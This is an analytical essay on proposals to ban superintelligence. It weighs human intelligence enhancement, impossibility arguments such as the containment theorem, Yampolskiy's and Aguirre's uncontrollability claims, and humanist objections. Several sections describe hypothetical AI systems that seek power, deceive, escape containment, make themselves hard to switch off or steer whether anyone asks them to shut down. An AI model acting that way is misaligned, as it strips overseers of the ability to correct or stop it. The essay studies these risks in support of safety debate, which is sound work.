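A ban on superintelligence would have to forbid brain emulation, in which a computer simulates a scanned human brain, or at least control it as strictly as other AI. Benson-Tilsen warns that even partial success could be a major advance toward AGI, and that small errors in the copy could give it alien values.

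### The wait

By 2026, no method on the list had produced a much more intelligent adult, and the techniques Benson-Tilsen favours were still research problems. One estimate, from the discussion below his *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. If that money arrived in 2027 and the work succeeded between 2032 and 2037, the first children could be born a year later and would turn 25 between 2058 and 2063. They would then need years or decades to solve alignment.

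Another participant guessed that the method would be ready in about 50 years, though he said he hadn't looked into it. He reasoned that regulators would want one lightly modified generation to reach adulthood in good health before allowing larger changes. This sounds closer to how medicine would handle an experiment on children than the faster estimate does.

Both estimates are a problem for the plan, because it depends on a ban. If a halt began in 2027 and lasted 20 years, the longer of Bourgon's two figures, it would end in 2047, more than a decade before the first enhanced children turned 25. For the plan to work, the halt would have to last much longer than Bourgon expects, or enhancement would have to arrive much sooner.

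Benson-Tilsen replies that AGI might be decades away even without a ban, and that methods for adults could be faster. He gives substantial probability both to AGI arriving within ten years and to it taking many decades. That uncertainty makes enhancement worth funding as a hedge, but a ban that lifts only when enhanced people approve would depend much more on enhancement succeeding.

A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* proposed reaching the goal in stages. Raising average IQ by two standard deviations would produce many more clever people to work on the next improvement. Working in stages makes the scientific target easier, but two stages would take about half a century if each has to wait for children to grow up.

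### Smarter without being wiser

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists ways that Benson-Tilsen's own project could make matters worse. He doesn't endorse all of them, but some gave him pause. The simplest is that enhancement would target IQ, because people can measure it, and wisdom could lag behind. He compares the result to a three-year-old with an adult's strength but not the self-control.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to be manageable if the enhanced people start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent only gradually, and work in a well-designed institution. They concede that people could reasonably fear a power grab. Their safeguards suit a small, chosen team of adults, but the strongest methods apply to embryos, and nobody can tell which embryos will grow up to be kind or to want to study alignment.

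Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement to be available to everyone. He thinks reserving it for the morally good would be neither feasible nor ethical, and he hopes wide access would let the decent majority keep reckless people in check. Universal access makes a ruling caste less likely, but it also makes anyone who wants to break the ban more capable. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* (2026) suggested subsidising cognitive upgrades only for people who also accept a moral one. That would require a definition of moral improvement and a method for producing it, and no such method exists.

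Another objection is that intelligence may not be what humanity lacks. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, who assumed his own IQ was 145, pointed out that millions of people are smarter than that and almost none of them work on the danger from AI. He concluded that strategic good sense has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking the question through, but expected to keep valuing enhancement highly. In part 1 he had argued that judgement is also a difficult cognitive task, and that nobody yet has the ideas needed to align AGI or to persuade almost everyone not to build it for a century. He may be right that those ideas are missing, but that doesn't explain why so few clever people work on the problem, which was the commenter's question.

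Benson-Tilsen also expects smarter AI researchers to see the danger more clearly and stop. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept building more powerful systems after their heads signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Fear of being overtaken by rivals is a reason to continue, and greater intelligence wouldn't remove it.

Enhancement could also undermine the ban directly. Benson-Tilsen notes that some research needs huge data centres, which governments can find and regulate, while theoretical work needs little more than ideas and ordinary computers. He expects enhanced people to speed up the theoretical work more, since it depends most on difficult ideas. They might find algorithms efficient enough for a small laboratory to build superintelligence. He also thinks alignment research would benefit less from extra brainpower, because it is harder to divide among many people and its most important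 problems appear only in real AGI.

He defends enhancement in general with a reversal test. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk, making them more intelligent probably would, because it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest. He admits that this isn't a proof. The present level might be special, he says, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a sudden change could overwhelm them. That objection favours enhancing people slowly, which would make the wait longer.

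Even if the plan works, everyone else would have to trust the result. Suppose that in 2070 a group of enhanced researchers announces a safe design that no ordinary expert can follow. The public could check the group's record on easier problems and ask whether independent groups agree, as people do now with specialists. But the decision would still depend heavily on trust, which would make public support harder to get. An unenhanced majority might well reject the design, and the enhanced researchers would have to accept that decision.

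### A second division among opponents of superintelligence

The philosopher Émile Torres wants superintelligence banned permanently and regards Yudkowsky and Soares as opponents. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), Torres agrees with them that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. But Torres thinks a controllable one would also end the human species, because its makers would use it to replace humans with "posthuman" successors.

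Torres supports the charge with remarks by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy existing, though he added that humanity doesn't face this choice. He has also questioned whether it would be ethical to have ordinary children once "transhuman" ones were possible. Torres calls this eugenics. The remark about children is more relevant here because it suggests how parents could come to feel obliged to choose an optional enhancement.

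Some of Torres's accusations go too far. Torres says that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as quickly as possible, which is hard to reconcile with their plan to wait for smarter researchers. Torres also accuses them of hiding their hopes from readers of the book, but its public supplement advocates enhancement. And making some researchers smarter doesn't commit anyone to replacing the human species. Still, Torres is right that many readers of the title would assume Yudkowsky and Soares never want anyone to build superintelligence.

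*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in Asterisk magazine, questioned the wider label that Torres uses for such views. It defines transhumanism, one of the beliefs under that label, as support for developing and using technologies that enhance humans. The plan is transhumanist by that definition, but calling it that doesn't show whether enhancing a researcher is wrong.

Torres is not the only critic. The Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes the genetic modification of future generations, republished an extract from Torres's article. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a joint statement, includes a line against "altering or replacing humanity". The Catholic Church objects to IVF and to discarding embryos, so it would reject embryo selection even to prevent disease. Methods for adults would avoid that objection, but people who believe humans shouldn't redesign themselves would still object.

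Public opinion is a further obstacle. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which between 13% and 28% of people favoured genetic testing of embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that support for IVF was similarly low before the first IVF baby in 1978 and then rose sharply. Support for enhancement might rise in the same way, but people would have to wait many years to judge an enhanced child, whereas they could see within months that the first IVF baby was healthy.

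Yudkowsky and Soares say people who disagree about human enhancement can work together to shut down frontier AI now and argue later about whether governments should subsidise enhancement or outlaw it. This can work for a treaty that covers only AI, since Torres and Yudkowsky could both support it without agreeing on anything else.

The argument is harder to postpone in practice, because a plan that takes at least 30 years has to start early. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares already invite biotechnology researchers, investors and policymakers to get in touch. *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* describes a 2026 funding round for human self-enhancement held by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker. Opponents of human enhancement have no reason to wait until the AI companies close before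 objecting to this work. They would also have to oppose the text of any ban that required enhanced researchers' approval before it could be lifted.

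## The case that superintelligence can never be made safe

Some opponents of superintelligence want a permanent ban because they think there is no way to make it safe, so there is no point in waiting for cleverer researchers to find one. Their arguments range from a simple point about experiments to a mathematical theorem, and some prove much more than others.

### What testing can show

Stop AI, a civil resistance group, argues that no experiment can show that AGI or superintelligence will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". The group thinks no benefit, not even curing cancer or fixing climate change, could justify building a system that might one day want something that leads to human extinction.

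The premise about experiments is correct. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, they would need about three million years of operation without a catastrophe, spread over many copies. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the tests.

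The need to keep a superintelligence safe forever is a weaker objection than it seems, because the risk could fall over time. If the yearly risk stays constant, disaster becomes almost certain in the long run. At 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. But if the risk were 1% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2%. Experiments couldn't establish that the risk would keep halving, though. That would require a theory of why the system behaves as it does.

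Engineers and doctors rely on theory in this way all the time. No experiment has shown that a vaccine will have no harmful effect a century later. Stop AI's standard, applied consistently, would rule out most technologies. It would perhaps also rule out having children, since no experiment can show that the next generation won't destroy humanity in a war. Stop AI therefore needs a reason to hold superintelligence to a stricter standard.

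One reason superintelligence may be harder to make safe than other technologies is the irreversibility and scale of a failure, which Yudkowsky and Soares also stress. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives another in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown is passive. Radioactive material doesn't try to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work to defeat any attempt to stop it.

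These differences justify demanding far better evidence for superintelligence than for a vaccine, but not certainty, because refusing to build superintelligence also carries some risk. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction would fail Stop AI's test even if it could prevent a pandemic that was far more likely. Stop AI also wants a federal AI agency whose members must believe that nobody can solve the control problem, which would make its conclusion hard to revise. Such an agency would avoid approving a flawed design but would also fail to recognise a sound one.

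### A theorem about harmful programs

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), use the theory of computing to argue that mathematical proof cannot get around the limits of testing, even though a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once.

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If one existed, somebody could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would finish, and then did the opposite. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem "undecidable" when no procedure can answer every case of it correctly.

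Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose the checker exists. Call it Harm(R, D). It takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and reports correctly whether running R on D would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something that harms humans.
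3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T finishes. It therefore harms humans exactly when T halts.
4. Run the checker on HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T halts:

   Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true if and only if T halts on I

5. T and I could be anything, so the checker would solve the halting problem in every case. Turing proved that impossible, so the checker can't exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could be arbitrarily complex. Containing the machine would mean blocking every harmful run and allowing every harmless one, which would require the kind of checker that cannot exist.

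The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on intelligence and applies equally to programs run on an ordinary computer with unlimited memory. Alfonseca himself extends the conclusion to AGI, which he thinks can't be fully controlled either, because it would be equivalent to a human being and nobody can control a human being in all circumstances (Yuan, 2021). That is true, but people live with one another anyway, so undecidability alone can't be a sufficient reason for a ban.

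In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge points out that developers don't need to check every possible program, only the one they intend to run. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also proved that an operating system's code does what its designers specified. Developers could make an AI system easier to check by designing it never to run arbitrary programs.

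A checker can also reject every program it can't prove safe, including many harmless ones. The theorem allows this because it rules out a checker that judges every program correctly, not one that wrongly rejects some harmless programs. Developers could help by building large systems from small parts they have proved safe, joined only in ways they have proved preserve safety.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They say that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. They don't think a machine that has to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change could be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that their theorem doesn't prove. They also concede that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily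 small but above zero. Many people who say "not yet" would accept an error rate that small.

Verification faces a bigger obstacle, which the theorem sets aside. To prove that a program is harmless, someone has to define harm precisely and describe the world well enough to trace the effects of the program's actions. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that people already have perfectly reliable rules, but nobody knows how to write them.

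Researchers can make the problem smaller by proving something less ambitious. Nayebi (2026) works on corrigibility, meaning that a system stays open to correction, shutdown and modification. A requirement such as "shut down when asked" is much easier to state than all human values. It still leaves difficult cases, because a superintelligence could influence whether anyone asks.

CSER also accepts that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a serious source of risk. Today's neural networks are much harder to verify than code written to be checkable. The theorem therefore gives little support to "never", but the difficulty of verifying these networks is a good reason not to build superintelligence with present methods.

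### Controlling something smarter than yourself

Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that advanced AI is unexplainable, unpredictable and uncontrollable. The argument goes roughly like this. A modern AI system contains so many numbers that any explanation short enough for a person to follow leaves most of them out. To predict every decision of a smarter system, a person would have to be as smart as the system. And people can't reliably control something they can neither understand nor predict.

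He also puts the burden of proof on the builders. *Uncontrollability of AI* (2024), a version of his paper on the subject, stresses that nobody has formally proved that people can control AGI or superintelligence. One of its epigraphs, attributed to "young Eliezer Yudkowsky", says it is impossible to prove an AI correct, though the older Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment looks unsolvable.

Yampolskiy is right that the burden of proof falls on builders, since they would be risking other people's lives. But the lack of a proof that superintelligence can be controlled doesn't show that control is impossible. His argument also doesn't establish that an unpredictable system must be uncontrollable. A beginner playing a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win. If the champion were playing on the beginner's side, the surprising moves would be welcome. People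 don't need to foresee everything a superintelligence does if they can be sure what its goals are and which limits it will stay within.

A controller doesn't always have to understand the whole system. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without tracking individual air molecules. Under control theory's law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to counter the different disturbances it faces. Two responses are enough for a thermostat because it only has to keep one quantity steady. People trying to stop a superintelligence from killing, deceiving or sidelining them would have to watch for far more, and the superintelligence might be looking for a possibility they had missed. Success in controlling simpler machines is therefore weak evidence that they would succeed, though the law doesn't show that they would fail.

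Yampolskiy's conclusions are less absolute than his titles. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that some types of control may be possible in certain situations, but that partial control is probably insufficient in most cases. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher who agrees with much of his argument, describes a friendly dispute between them. Yampolskiy suggested that research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought it was more like from one in a trillion to two in a trillion.

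A 2% chance of success is an excellent reason not to build superintelligence. But it is an estimate, and research could raise it further.

Hunt goes further than Yampolskiy and argues that probable safety isn't enough, because a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its restraints, however small. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect, and that solutions are either good enough or not. Whether imperfect containment is good enough depends on whether the system is trying to escape. A lock that one key in a million can open protects very well against someone who tries a key at random, but poorly against a burglar who can work out which key fits. A system's makers therefore have to get its aims right before they can rely on imperfect containment. Hunt says the control problem has no solution, yet he asks only for a pause while humanity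 debates what to do.

### Machines that maintain themselves

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that even machines with no goal of harming anyone would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people. Ellen sets out the argument in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, where he suggests that safe AGI may be the perpetual motion machine of our time. He defines AGI as machinery that learns and can run, repair and replace its own parts without people.

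Parts wear out, so the machinery would have to operate mines, chemical plants and chip factories. As it learned and rebuilt itself, its code and components would vary. Some variants would happen to affect their surroundings in ways that helped them last longer or get copied more often. These variants would become more common, whether or not the AI intended it, and over time the surroundings would come to suit the machines. Ellen calls this "substrate-needs convergence". It differs from the more familiar worry that an AI would deliberately gather resources because they are useful for almost any goal.

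Conditions that suit machines can kill people. Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400°C, and computers run best in cold that would freeze a human body. Ellen concludes that human extinction would be certain in the long run.

A participant in the discussion of Ellen's essay objected that an aligned superintelligence might notice the drift and correct it. Ellen answers that all control works through a feedback loop, in which the system has to detect an effect, model it, predict where it will lead, compare that with what people need, and then act. Ellen argues that the system would miss something at each step and that the errors would compound.

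The missed effects would not necessarily be lethal. People can work in factories that melt silicon because the heat stays inside the furnace. Ellen accepts that machines can control temperature and pressure locally, but says they would also need countless other conditions that they couldn't control. His case depends on those conditions, but he doesn't show that any would become deadly faster than a superintelligence could respond.

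Cancer is a useful comparison because it is a form of natural selection inside the body, favouring cells that multiply at the body's expense. Most bodies hold it back for decades and many eventually fail, so Ellen is right that selection can wear down a control system. But the outcome depends on how quickly harmful variants arise and how well the body removes them. Ellen leaves out the formal reasoning and doesn't estimate either for machines. Computers can copy code almost without error, which might make selection much slower than it is among cells.

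The argument also includes no timescale for extinction, which would be a powerful reason for a ban if it came within a century but a much weaker one if it came after ten million years. A superintelligence that relied on factories run by people would fall outside Ellen's definition of AGI. If he is right, governments could in theory ban only machinery that maintains itself without people, though a superintelligence might not stay dependent for long.

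*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a faster kind of selection, driven by competition. Companies and governments adopt whichever AI agents best help them beat their rivals, and those agents tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. Some make themselves essential to power grids or financial systems, which makes them harder to switch off. This mechanism is more plausible in the near term, since it needs only ordinary commercial and military rivalry. But it can be addressed without a permanent ban, because a single, globally monitored project, like the one Scher and colleagues suggest as a condition for ending MIRI's treaty, would remove much of the competitive pressure.

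### Power that its makers cannot keep

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that a country that built superintelligence would soon lose control of it. Unlike a tool, which gives power to its user, a superintelligence that acted on its own would take power from the people who built it. People who accept that superintelligence is dangerous may still want their own country to build it first, in the hope of controlling it, but on this argument winning the race would determine only who released it.

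Aguirre says people have meaningful control over a system if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He considers this essentially unattainable for superintelligence. People would face a faster and more strategic opponent in any conflict, and even without one they couldn't keep up with it. Competition would also push companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions.

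One analogy is meant to show how people could lose control without a conflict. A chief executive experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of her company, so she lives through about a week in a year of the company's time. During what feels to her like eight hours of sleep, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. As Clark (2025) describes it in *Import AI 435*, well-meaning staff find ways around her because the company can't wait, and they gradually take over her decisions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies developing the most advanced AI, finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

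The argument that people think too slowly to control a superintelligence is persuasive, but slow overseers do sometimes control fast organisations. Shareholders may meet once a year and courts take months to decide a case, yet both restrain companies through rules set in advance, audits and the power to dismiss people. However, they depend on auditors and police who think about as fast as the staff they are watching. Only other AI systems could watch a superintelligence at its own speed, and then people would have to trust those systems.

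Speed depends partly on hardware, so a government could also limit how fast a superintelligence runs, but it would fall behind any rival that didn't. Control would then be impossible because of the race, which a treaty could end.

People can also lose some control to AI much weaker than superintelligence. A manager who approves an AI system's recommendations because she has no time to check them has already given up part of her authority. This is one reason to start a ban at AGI instead of waiting for superintelligence.

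Although Aguirre calls superintelligence "fundamentally uncontrollable", he allows that there might in theory be a technical way to build it under control. Developers would have to formally verify their systems, take extreme care and expand capabilities gradually. He says this would almost completely reverse their present priorities. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI newsletter November 2025* likewise limits his conclusion to "the current development path". Both passages fit the "not yet" reading of his earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*.

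Even if his argument about control succeeds, it doesn't rule out a benevolent "sovereign" system. Someone willing to live under one could accept almost everything he says and still want to build one.

### Which arguments support "never"

Each argument needs a further premise before it can justify a permanent ban.

| Argument | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Experiments can't show that a system will stay safe forever | No theory could ever fill the gap, and no risk of extinction is small enough to accept |
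| No checker can judge every program | Every superintelligence worth building is a program that nobody could verify |
| People can't control what they can't explain or predict | Its aims and limits would stay beyond human understanding, however much the science improved |
| Self-maintaining machines would make the world lethal | Selection would always overcome correction, and soon enough to matter |
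| Superintelligence would absorb its makers' power | The verified, gradual route that Aguirre describes would always fail |

Landry and Ellen's argument comes closest to supporting "never" on its own, because it is meant to cover every design that can maintain itself, but it is also the least well established. Yampolskiy's argument would support "never" if control were strictly impossible, but he thinks there is a small chance of control. The evidence is better for the more modest claim that nobody should build superintelligence with methods like today's, under competitive pressure and without reliable verification.

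But someone who says "never" because of risk doesn't need to prove that safe superintelligence is impossible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that researchers will find a safety method that works, and that experts would accept it. Suppose also that, if researchers don't find one, there is a 20% chance that experts will be fooled by a method that fails. Experts would then accept a working method 10% of the time and a faulty one 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.2), so about 64% of accepted methods would be faulty. If the chance of being fooled were only 1%, that figure would drop to about 8%.

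These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a person could reasonably distrust a method that almost every expert had accepted, even without finding the flaw. The less likely a solution seems beforehand, the more reliable the judges must be before their approval should change anyone's mind.

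## Humanist arguments against ever building superintelligence

Some opponents of superintelligence would say "never" even if somebody proved it safe, because they object to what it would do to human life. Most of the writers they can draw on were writing about other subjects. The environmentalist Bill McKibben was mainly attacking genetic engineering, and the philosophers Hans Jonas and Bernard Williams wrote long before the campaign for a ban. Some of their arguments apply to superintelligence better than others.

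### Would people still govern themselves?

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) takes one version of the argument from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy read the passage in a book by Ray Kurzweil and was troubled by it before he turned the page and learned who had written it. He calls the bombings murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without machines seizing power or people deliberately surrendering it. Eventually the decisions would become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

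The full argument has four premises:

1. People govern themselves only if their own choices settle the important questions, and they could still choose otherwise.
2. A safe superintelligence would make better decisions than people on nearly all of these questions.
3. People would therefore hand over more and more decisions, until they couldn't take them back.
4. Self-government is worth more than the better results.

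If all four are true, people should never build superintelligence, however safe it is.

Aguirre (2024) argues in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* that solving alignment wouldn't be enough, because an AI system can't be both totally obedient and totally benevolent. People sometimes want harmful things, and a benevolent system would have to refuse them. Aguirre also thinks "advice" is the wrong word when the adviser is far more powerful than the person it advises, because the person couldn't follow its reasons or tell whether it could have argued just as convincingly for the opposite.

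But a benevolent superintelligence might value self-government too. It could cure diseases on request and prevent human extinction but refuse to run anything else, as a good parent lets an adult daughter make her own mistakes. Democracies already withhold some decisions from people who might decide better. A panel of economists could perhaps design a better tax system than a parliament, and an experienced judge might reach more accurate verdicts than twelve jurors, yet many countries keep both parliaments and juries. The third premise is a prediction about what people would choose, and a constitution could reserve some choices for humans. Competition between countries would make this harder, unless a treaty reduced the pressure.

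A humanist can answer that these people would govern themselves only because the superintelligence let them. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a slave whose kind master never interferes is still not free. By that standard, people would be unfree however well a superintelligence behaved, and the objection would be permanent. But the standard is hard to apply consistently. Canada has a neighbour that could conquer it, yet most people would call it self-governing. Canada does have allies, whereas nobody could restrain a superintelligence that changed its mind. People's freedom might then depend on whether its makers could build in limits that it couldn't remove, which is partly a question for safety research after all.

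People might also be happy to stop governing themselves. Kaczynski thought they would then be no freer than domestic animals. Jonas gives a fuller objection in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that modern technology gives people power over the distant future, and that they must use it only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thought humans must remain capable of taking responsibility, even if they would be content without it, so the present generation must not leave behind comfortable descendants who have nothing to be responsible for.

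Jonas comes close to a permanent duty, because each generation would owe this to the next. But a permanent ban also takes away perhaps the biggest decision those descendants could ever make. One answer is John Stuart Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery, that freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up. This works if building superintelligence would be an irreversible surrender, but not if people could switch it off and resume governing. Jonas also allowed an exception to his rule against gambling with humanity's existence or essence. Nobody may take that gamble to improve life, but taking it to prevent a supreme evil might be justifiable. His principle might therefore permit building a superintelligence if nothing else could stop a plague from killing everyone.

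### Would effort still have a point?

McKibben (2003), in *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy*, describes running a marathon in Ottawa at 41. He had trained for months to finish in three hours and 20 minutes, a target he calls arbitrary. Around mile 23 he found that training alone wouldn't get him to the finish, and the race was becoming a test of mind more than body. According to a review quoted by his publisher, Macmillan, the marathon runner's striving is one of McKibben's examples of what makes people human.

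In *Enough*, published the same year, McKibben warns that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology could each take humanity past a point of no return and strip life of its meaning. He gives most attention to genetic engineering. The Nation's *Germline Warfare* describes the book as an extension of his earlier work on the environment, with human nature now under threat. Elsewhere McKibben asks readers to imagine being a child whose parents had engineered her for piety and devotion, and who could never be sure that the devotion was her own. Reason's *Enough Already*, a hostile review, quotes his claim that these technologies would eventually destroy "the possibility of meaningful choice".

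McKibben's worry about engineered children doesn't carry over easily to superintelligence. A genetically engineered runner might wonder whether her parents' clinic deserved the credit for her victory. A superintelligence wouldn't change her body, but it would be better than people at almost everything. To turn the worry into an argument against building superintelligence, someone would have to claim that a good life requires effort, that effort has a point only when the result depends on it, and that no important result would depend on human effort once superintelligence existed.

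Joy supports the claim that effort matters by citing a Greek idea of happiness as using one's powers well, in a life that gives them scope. But the claim that effort is pointless unless the result depends on it is often false. Cars could outrun marathon runners long before McKibben entered his race, and he kept running even after a stronger runner passed him. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a phone can now beat anyone, but millions of people still play chess and follow human champions.

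Chess is a poor comparison for medicine, however, because a chess player wants to win by her own play, whereas a cancer researcher wants patients to live. If a machine could cure them tomorrow, she could continue her research only as a hobby. Leaving a few diseases uncured so that she could work on them would be monstrous to the patients. People who find purpose in being useful to strangers would lose something real, but those whose families need them would lose less, since a child wants her own father at the school play even if a machine would be better company.

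In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Senator Bernie Sanders also asks whether AI could redefine what it means to be human, because people's emotional and intellectual development depends on other people. But this harm would depend on how people used AI. A chatbot far short of superintelligence could replace a friend, and a superintelligence might encourage its users to go out and meet people.

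The same is true of the researcher. Most people who want a ban on superintelligence would allow a narrow program that designs cancer drugs better than she can. If her loss of purpose justifies banning superintelligence, it also justifies banning that program, and few people would tell a patient to go without treatment so that a scientist can feel needed. The loss is a real harm, but it can't justify a permanent ban by itself.

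### Should humanity create its successor?

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He opened an article in The Atlantic that October by asking whether humans should remain in control of the planet or give way to a new dominant species. He expected the question to sound absurd, but Joy had already found respected computer scientists who were comfortable with the idea. Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher, believed that robots would eventually succeed humans. Danny Hillis, a computer designer, expected people to merge with robots so gradually that they would get used to it.

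One humanist argument against ever building superintelligence has two premises. The first is that a superintelligence acting on its own would replace humans in the role of shaping the future. The second is that humans have good reason to keep that role even if something better could fill it. If both are true, humans should never build such a superintelligence.

Joy gives two reasons for not building a successor to humanity. He writes that his grandmother would have thought it arrogant to design a robotic "replacement species" when people have so much trouble making simple things work. A proof of safety would answer that objection, but not his fear that people who copied their minds into machines would lose their humanity, and that the resulting robots would "in no sense be our children". *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy, called his thoughts about relinquishment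 unrealistic. If that is right, humanity may fail to avoid a successor, but it doesn't follow that humanity should want one.

Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, may have had a similar fear. In a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, she said the pursuit of superintelligence threatens "the very foundations of our common humanity". She didn't say what those foundations are or how the damage would happen. The Statement she signed would allow superintelligence once its conditions are met.

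Critics can call all of this species prejudice and ask why anyone should prefer humans to a machine that could think, feel and act better than any of them. The philosopher Peter Singer and others compare favouring one's own species to racism. Williams answered the comparison in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but argued that nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could matter. So people who value human life from a human point of view are not making a mistake about its cosmic importance. He thought racism was different, partly because racists usually have to invent further claims about the people they despise, while "She's a human being" can be a reason for helping someone without any such claims.

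Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who study humanity and conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He thought the right question to ask a human who agreed with them was "Which side are you on?" Yudkowsky has said that he would, if there were no other way, sacrifice humanity for superintelligences that care about each other, so he is a real example of someone who would, in that case, side against humanity.

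Williams makes a good case that humans have no duty to step aside, but his argument only partly supports a ban. Someone wholly on humanity's side could still want a superintelligence that works for humans. People who think of intelligent machines as their descendants could also be partial to those machines, and Williams can't object that they have misjudged what matters to the universe, since he holds that nothing does. Nor would partiality to humans justify mistreating machines that could suffer. The argument gives humanists a permanent objection to creating a successor, but to oppose an obedient superintelligence they would have to rely on the argument about self-government.

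### A test for status quo bias

Benson-Tilsen defends human enhancement with the reversal test, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord introduced in a 2006 paper on the same subject. They designed it to expose status quo bias, the habit of rejecting a change simply because it is a change. Under the test, anyone who thinks both more and less of something would be bad should explain why the present amount is about right.

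The test can be applied to machines. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would make life worse probably doesn't want less capable software in hospitals either. If so, they need to explain why the best level of machine intelligence would be just below superintelligence.

Humanists who care about self-government can explain why machines should improve up to a certain level and no further. Past that level, machines would make people's decisions instead of helping to carry them out. Stopping earlier would give up some of the benefits of better tools without making people any freer. The same argument works for humanists who object to creating a successor to humanity. It works less well for those who worry about machines replacing human effort, because every improvement in tools makes some effort unnecessary, which leaves no obvious place to stop. They may have to admit that they'd prefer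 a world without some existing machines.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a "double reversal test", in which people first adapt to a change and then have to decide whether to undo it. To apply it to superintelligence, we can imagine that humans have always lived under a benevolent superintelligence left behind by an earlier civilisation. It has prevented wars and cured diseases, but it is now wearing out. Anyone who would repair it but would never build one needs to explain why the two choices differ.

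One good explanation is that a sudden breakdown would kill people who had come to depend on the superintelligence. So suppose people could phase it out safely over 200 years, after which their descendants would govern themselves and face war and cancer again. A consistent humanist would choose to do so. A person could coherently hold that position forever, but it would probably attract far fewer supporters than opposition to building superintelligence does today.

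### Are tools enough?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both told the Future of Life Institute that superintelligence is "completely unnecessary". If tool AI can provide nearly everything people want from superintelligence, the remaining benefits might not justify even a modest loss of self-government or purpose.

Aguirre argues this in detail by sorting the benefits people hope for. Cures for disease, the reversal of ageing and clean energy would be almost entirely good, and he thinks tools could achieve many of them, though more slowly. Designer organisms, molecular manufacturing, uploaded minds and exotic physics could do immense harm as well as good, and society has no institutions ready to manage them. Superhuman planning and decision support would mean machines telling people what to do. He adds that much of the race is about power, and that other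 people have no reason to let the companies take it.

Some narrow tools are already remarkable. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes, used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4. Aguirre also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth without any bigger ones. To go further, developers could connect many components that exchange messages people can read. The whole system could be both very general and superhuman, though no single opaque component would be.

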